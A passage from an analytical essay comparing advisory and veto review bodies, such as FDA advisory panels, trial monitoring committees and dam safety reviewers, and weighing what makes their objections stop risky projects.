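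A data monitoring committee is the only body in the table that normally holds evidence the decision-maker lacks. A sponsor that wants to dispute its recommendation has to look at the results, which may spoil the trial. When decision-makers have the same evidence as the objectors, they can interpret it themselves and overrule the objectors, as Griffin did over STS-121 and Andrus did over Auburn.

Powerful review bodies did badly when they had poor information. The Hopkins board didn't know that hexamethonium could damage the lungs, and Michigan took 16 months to work out that Edenville failed its standard. Toddbrook is the closest to a controlled test, because its inspecting engineers had similar legal powers for decades, but only the one who read the drawings questioned the spillway.

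Information alone was not enough, though. FERC knew for 19 years that Edenville's spillways were too small. TÜV SÜD's engineers had the alarming number for Brumadinho and the power to refuse a certificate, but they signed it.

The cases support the broad claim that reviewers need good evidence before any power is useful. The narrower claim, that exclusive access to the evidence matters more than legal power, rests on only one kind of body, the monitoring committee. These committees also have other advantages, because deaths in two equal groups of patients are much easier to compare than opinions about how far a fault might move, and a manager can understand the numbers at once.

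### Who picks the reviewers

Coast depended on its customers' fees, and Vale chose and paid its auditor, so both cases fit the claim that a review body chosen by a project's proponent rarely stops the project. Drug trials are the main evidence against it. Pfizer funded the monitoring board for its trial, as company sponsors usually do. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* reports that a late-stage trial of AstraZeneca's cancer drug Truqap ended when an external data board found that it would probably fail. Axon had also picked the board that voted against its drones.

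Vale's history suggests that letting a company choose its reviewer is tolerable if it can choose only once. If prosecutors are right, two consultancies refused Vale even though it was paying them, but their refusals failed because Vale could ask TÜV SÜD instead. A device company can shop for an ethics board in much the same way. By contrast, a drug company can't easily replace its monitoring committee halfway through a trial, since the FDA may later read the minutes.

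A regulator could also pick advisers who are sympathetic to it. Half of the voting members at 88 FDA meetings between 2017 and 2021 were temporary, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. If the FDA had been choosing them for their sympathy, its decisions should have matched their votes much more often than the votes of permanent members. The agreement rates were 87.5% for temporary members and 80.7% for permanent members, a gap that could easily be chance.

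Those figures predate the recent changes. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House must now approve new members. Fidler reports in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (2026) that in July 2026 a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, which are small protein fragments, despite little evidence that they were safe or effective. Fidler called the vote a victory for the health secretary's agenda. Seven of the panel's members had ties to peptide businesses, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026). Those ties don't prove that anyone voted for money, but such a panel is much less likely to stop something its appointers want.

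### Publication

Axon backed down within days after its board members published their objections, and AstraZeneca corrected its vaccine figure within days after the government published the monitoring board's concern. At Auburn, the Interior Secretary had to deal with an estimate that Congress and the newspapers were already discussing.

Some cases count against the claim that publicity makes advice harder to override. Pfizer followed confidential advice on the day it arrived, while Griffin launched STS-121 with two public objections on the record. The FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after a panel voted almost unanimously against it in an open meeting. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), which covers FDA decisions from 2008 to 2015, found that media coverage made no detectable difference to how often the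 agency departed from advice, while a more united panel made a departure less likely, as RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree* reports. That is only moderate evidence against the claim, because nearly all of these meetings were open, so the study compares advice that got a lot of attention with advice that got a little, rather than public advice with secret advice.

Publishing advice can also lead decision-makers to stop asking for it. In 1966, the AEC negotiated with its reactor advisers over a letter that the advisers then held back. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, interprets the FDA's reluctance to reconvene panels before controversial reversals as a way to avoid scrutiny. The agency may also have had practical reasons, such as the cost of a meeting. Either way, publication helps only if officials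 have to ask for the advice, a duty that the NRC's new rule would weaken.

### The cost of stopping

Axon paused its drones only three days after announcing them, and the bird flu papers came out a few months late. Ending a drug trial is also far simpler than draining a lake, and no regulator ordered the lake at Edenville drained.

The FDA can follow a negative vote on a new drug by refusing approval, which keeps the drug off the market. But a drug already on sale stays there until the FDA acts, and restricting it upsets patients, doctors and the company. In the study of 2008 to 2015, the FDA departed from its advisers at 13 of 27 meetings about safety actions, and in 12 of those cases (44% of all the meetings) it had not taken the recommended step within a year. Among the new drugs that panels opposed in Daval's sample, the FDA had approved only 12% within a year.

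Daval and colleagues found much better compliance on safety, with the FDA following 23 of 26 votes and declining to act on the other three. They allowed more time, so some of the difference may be slowness rather than refusal, though patients keep taking the drug while the agency is slow. In at least one case the FDA was stricter than its advisers, asking for the withdrawal of two uses of the cancer drug atezolizumab after they had voted to keep them.

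The cost of stopping doesn't explain every case. Torcetrapib was abandoned even though stopping it was enormously expensive. At Toddbrook, the engineer didn't require the water to be lowered, although that would have been fairly cheap and easy to reverse. Still, the cases support this claim better than the other four. It also suggests that a reviewer who must ask for something expensive should ask for a cheap temporary stop first.

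### A regulator behind the reviewer

Advice may look stronger than it is when a regulator has the power to act on it. Pfizer's committee had no power over Pfizer, but the company needed the FDA's approval to sell torcetrapib, and the FDA could have stopped the trial itself. Similarly, FERC can enforce a dam board's advice when the owner has rejected it. On this view, the regulator's veto halts projects, and the adviser supplies the reason to use it.

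CAST is the best evidence that a regulator's power over the sponsor doesn't fully explain which projects stopped. The trial's sponsor was a government institute with no drug to get approved, and the trial stopped anyway. Axon also stopped, and it needed no federal licence for its drones, though its customers were police departments and public anger could hurt sales. Regulators were also present in three cases where they failed. The regulator at Brumadinho hadn't seen the warning, the one at Edenville had no threat that the owner feared, and the one overseeing Coast didn't know the study existed.

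A regulator strengthens advisory review when it will learn what the reviewer said and can impose consequences the proponent wants to avoid. Drug trials meet both conditions, so they are a poor guide to how well advisers would do in a field without a regulator. Privately funded laboratories or AI companies would be the best test of advice on its own, but they publish the least.

### What these cases cannot settle

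Most of these cases are known because something went wrong. Investigators reconstructed the emails at Toddbrook, but nobody has written up the reservoirs where an engineer's order worked. This biases the table against binding powers in particular, because a project that was rightly refused was never built. The table also leaves out advisers who succeeded in private.

Because the cases were chosen for being famous, the four or five halts on each side can't show how often each design stops projects. A different choice of cases would give different totals. The FDA figures avoid this problem, but they cover one agency that picks which drugs its panels see. Several of the recorded halts also depend on the accounts of witnesses with a stake in the matter, including the chair of OpenAI's committee.

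Nobody seems to have compared similar projects under advisory and veto power, which is the comparison this question needs. The gene therapy panel lost its vote in 1997, but the effect is hard to isolate because the field, the trials and the FDA's role were all changing then. NIH may soon make a better comparison possible. If it adopts its August draft, some laboratory work that can now start with notice alone will need approval first. Researchers could use the minutes that universities have had to post since June 2025 to count how many proposals committees stopped or changed before and after the switch.

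### The price of each power

A veto makes every project wait, including safe ones like the rare-disease study that IFP described. It also blocks more sound projects than advice does, as in the two-reviewer model. A veto gives proponents a reason to pressure the reviewer whose signature they need, as one TÜV SÜD engineer expected Vale to do. A reviewer who has to approve everything may also stop reading carefully, as the boards at Hopkins did.

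Advice avoids some of this, but it has drawbacks too. Sydnexis, which makes a treatment for short-sightedness in children, told Lawrence that it had spent millions preparing for an FDA panel that the agency then cancelled. Decision-makers who follow advice also repeat its mistakes. Half of the drugs that the FDA eventually approved after a negative vote took more than 700 days to get there, and some patients may have been waiting for a good drug. Officials can also use advice to shield themselves from criticism, and some FDA staff thought the agency had held unnecessary meetings for that reason.

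The larger drawback of advisory review is that a project's proponent can ignore the most important objection. That is much worse for people living below a dam than for people filling in a survey.

A useful middle option between advisory and veto power makes a project wait for the reviewers' advice but lets the decision-maker reject that advice. Reactor applicants have worked under this rule since 1957, and gene therapy researchers did from 2000 to 2019. It blocks fewer sound projects than a veto and makes it harder to launch a project before it has been reviewed. The review needs a deadline, because otherwise a slow reviewer can in effect veto a project. The deadline should run from when the reviewer has a complete file, so that a proponent can't use up the time by withholding evidence.
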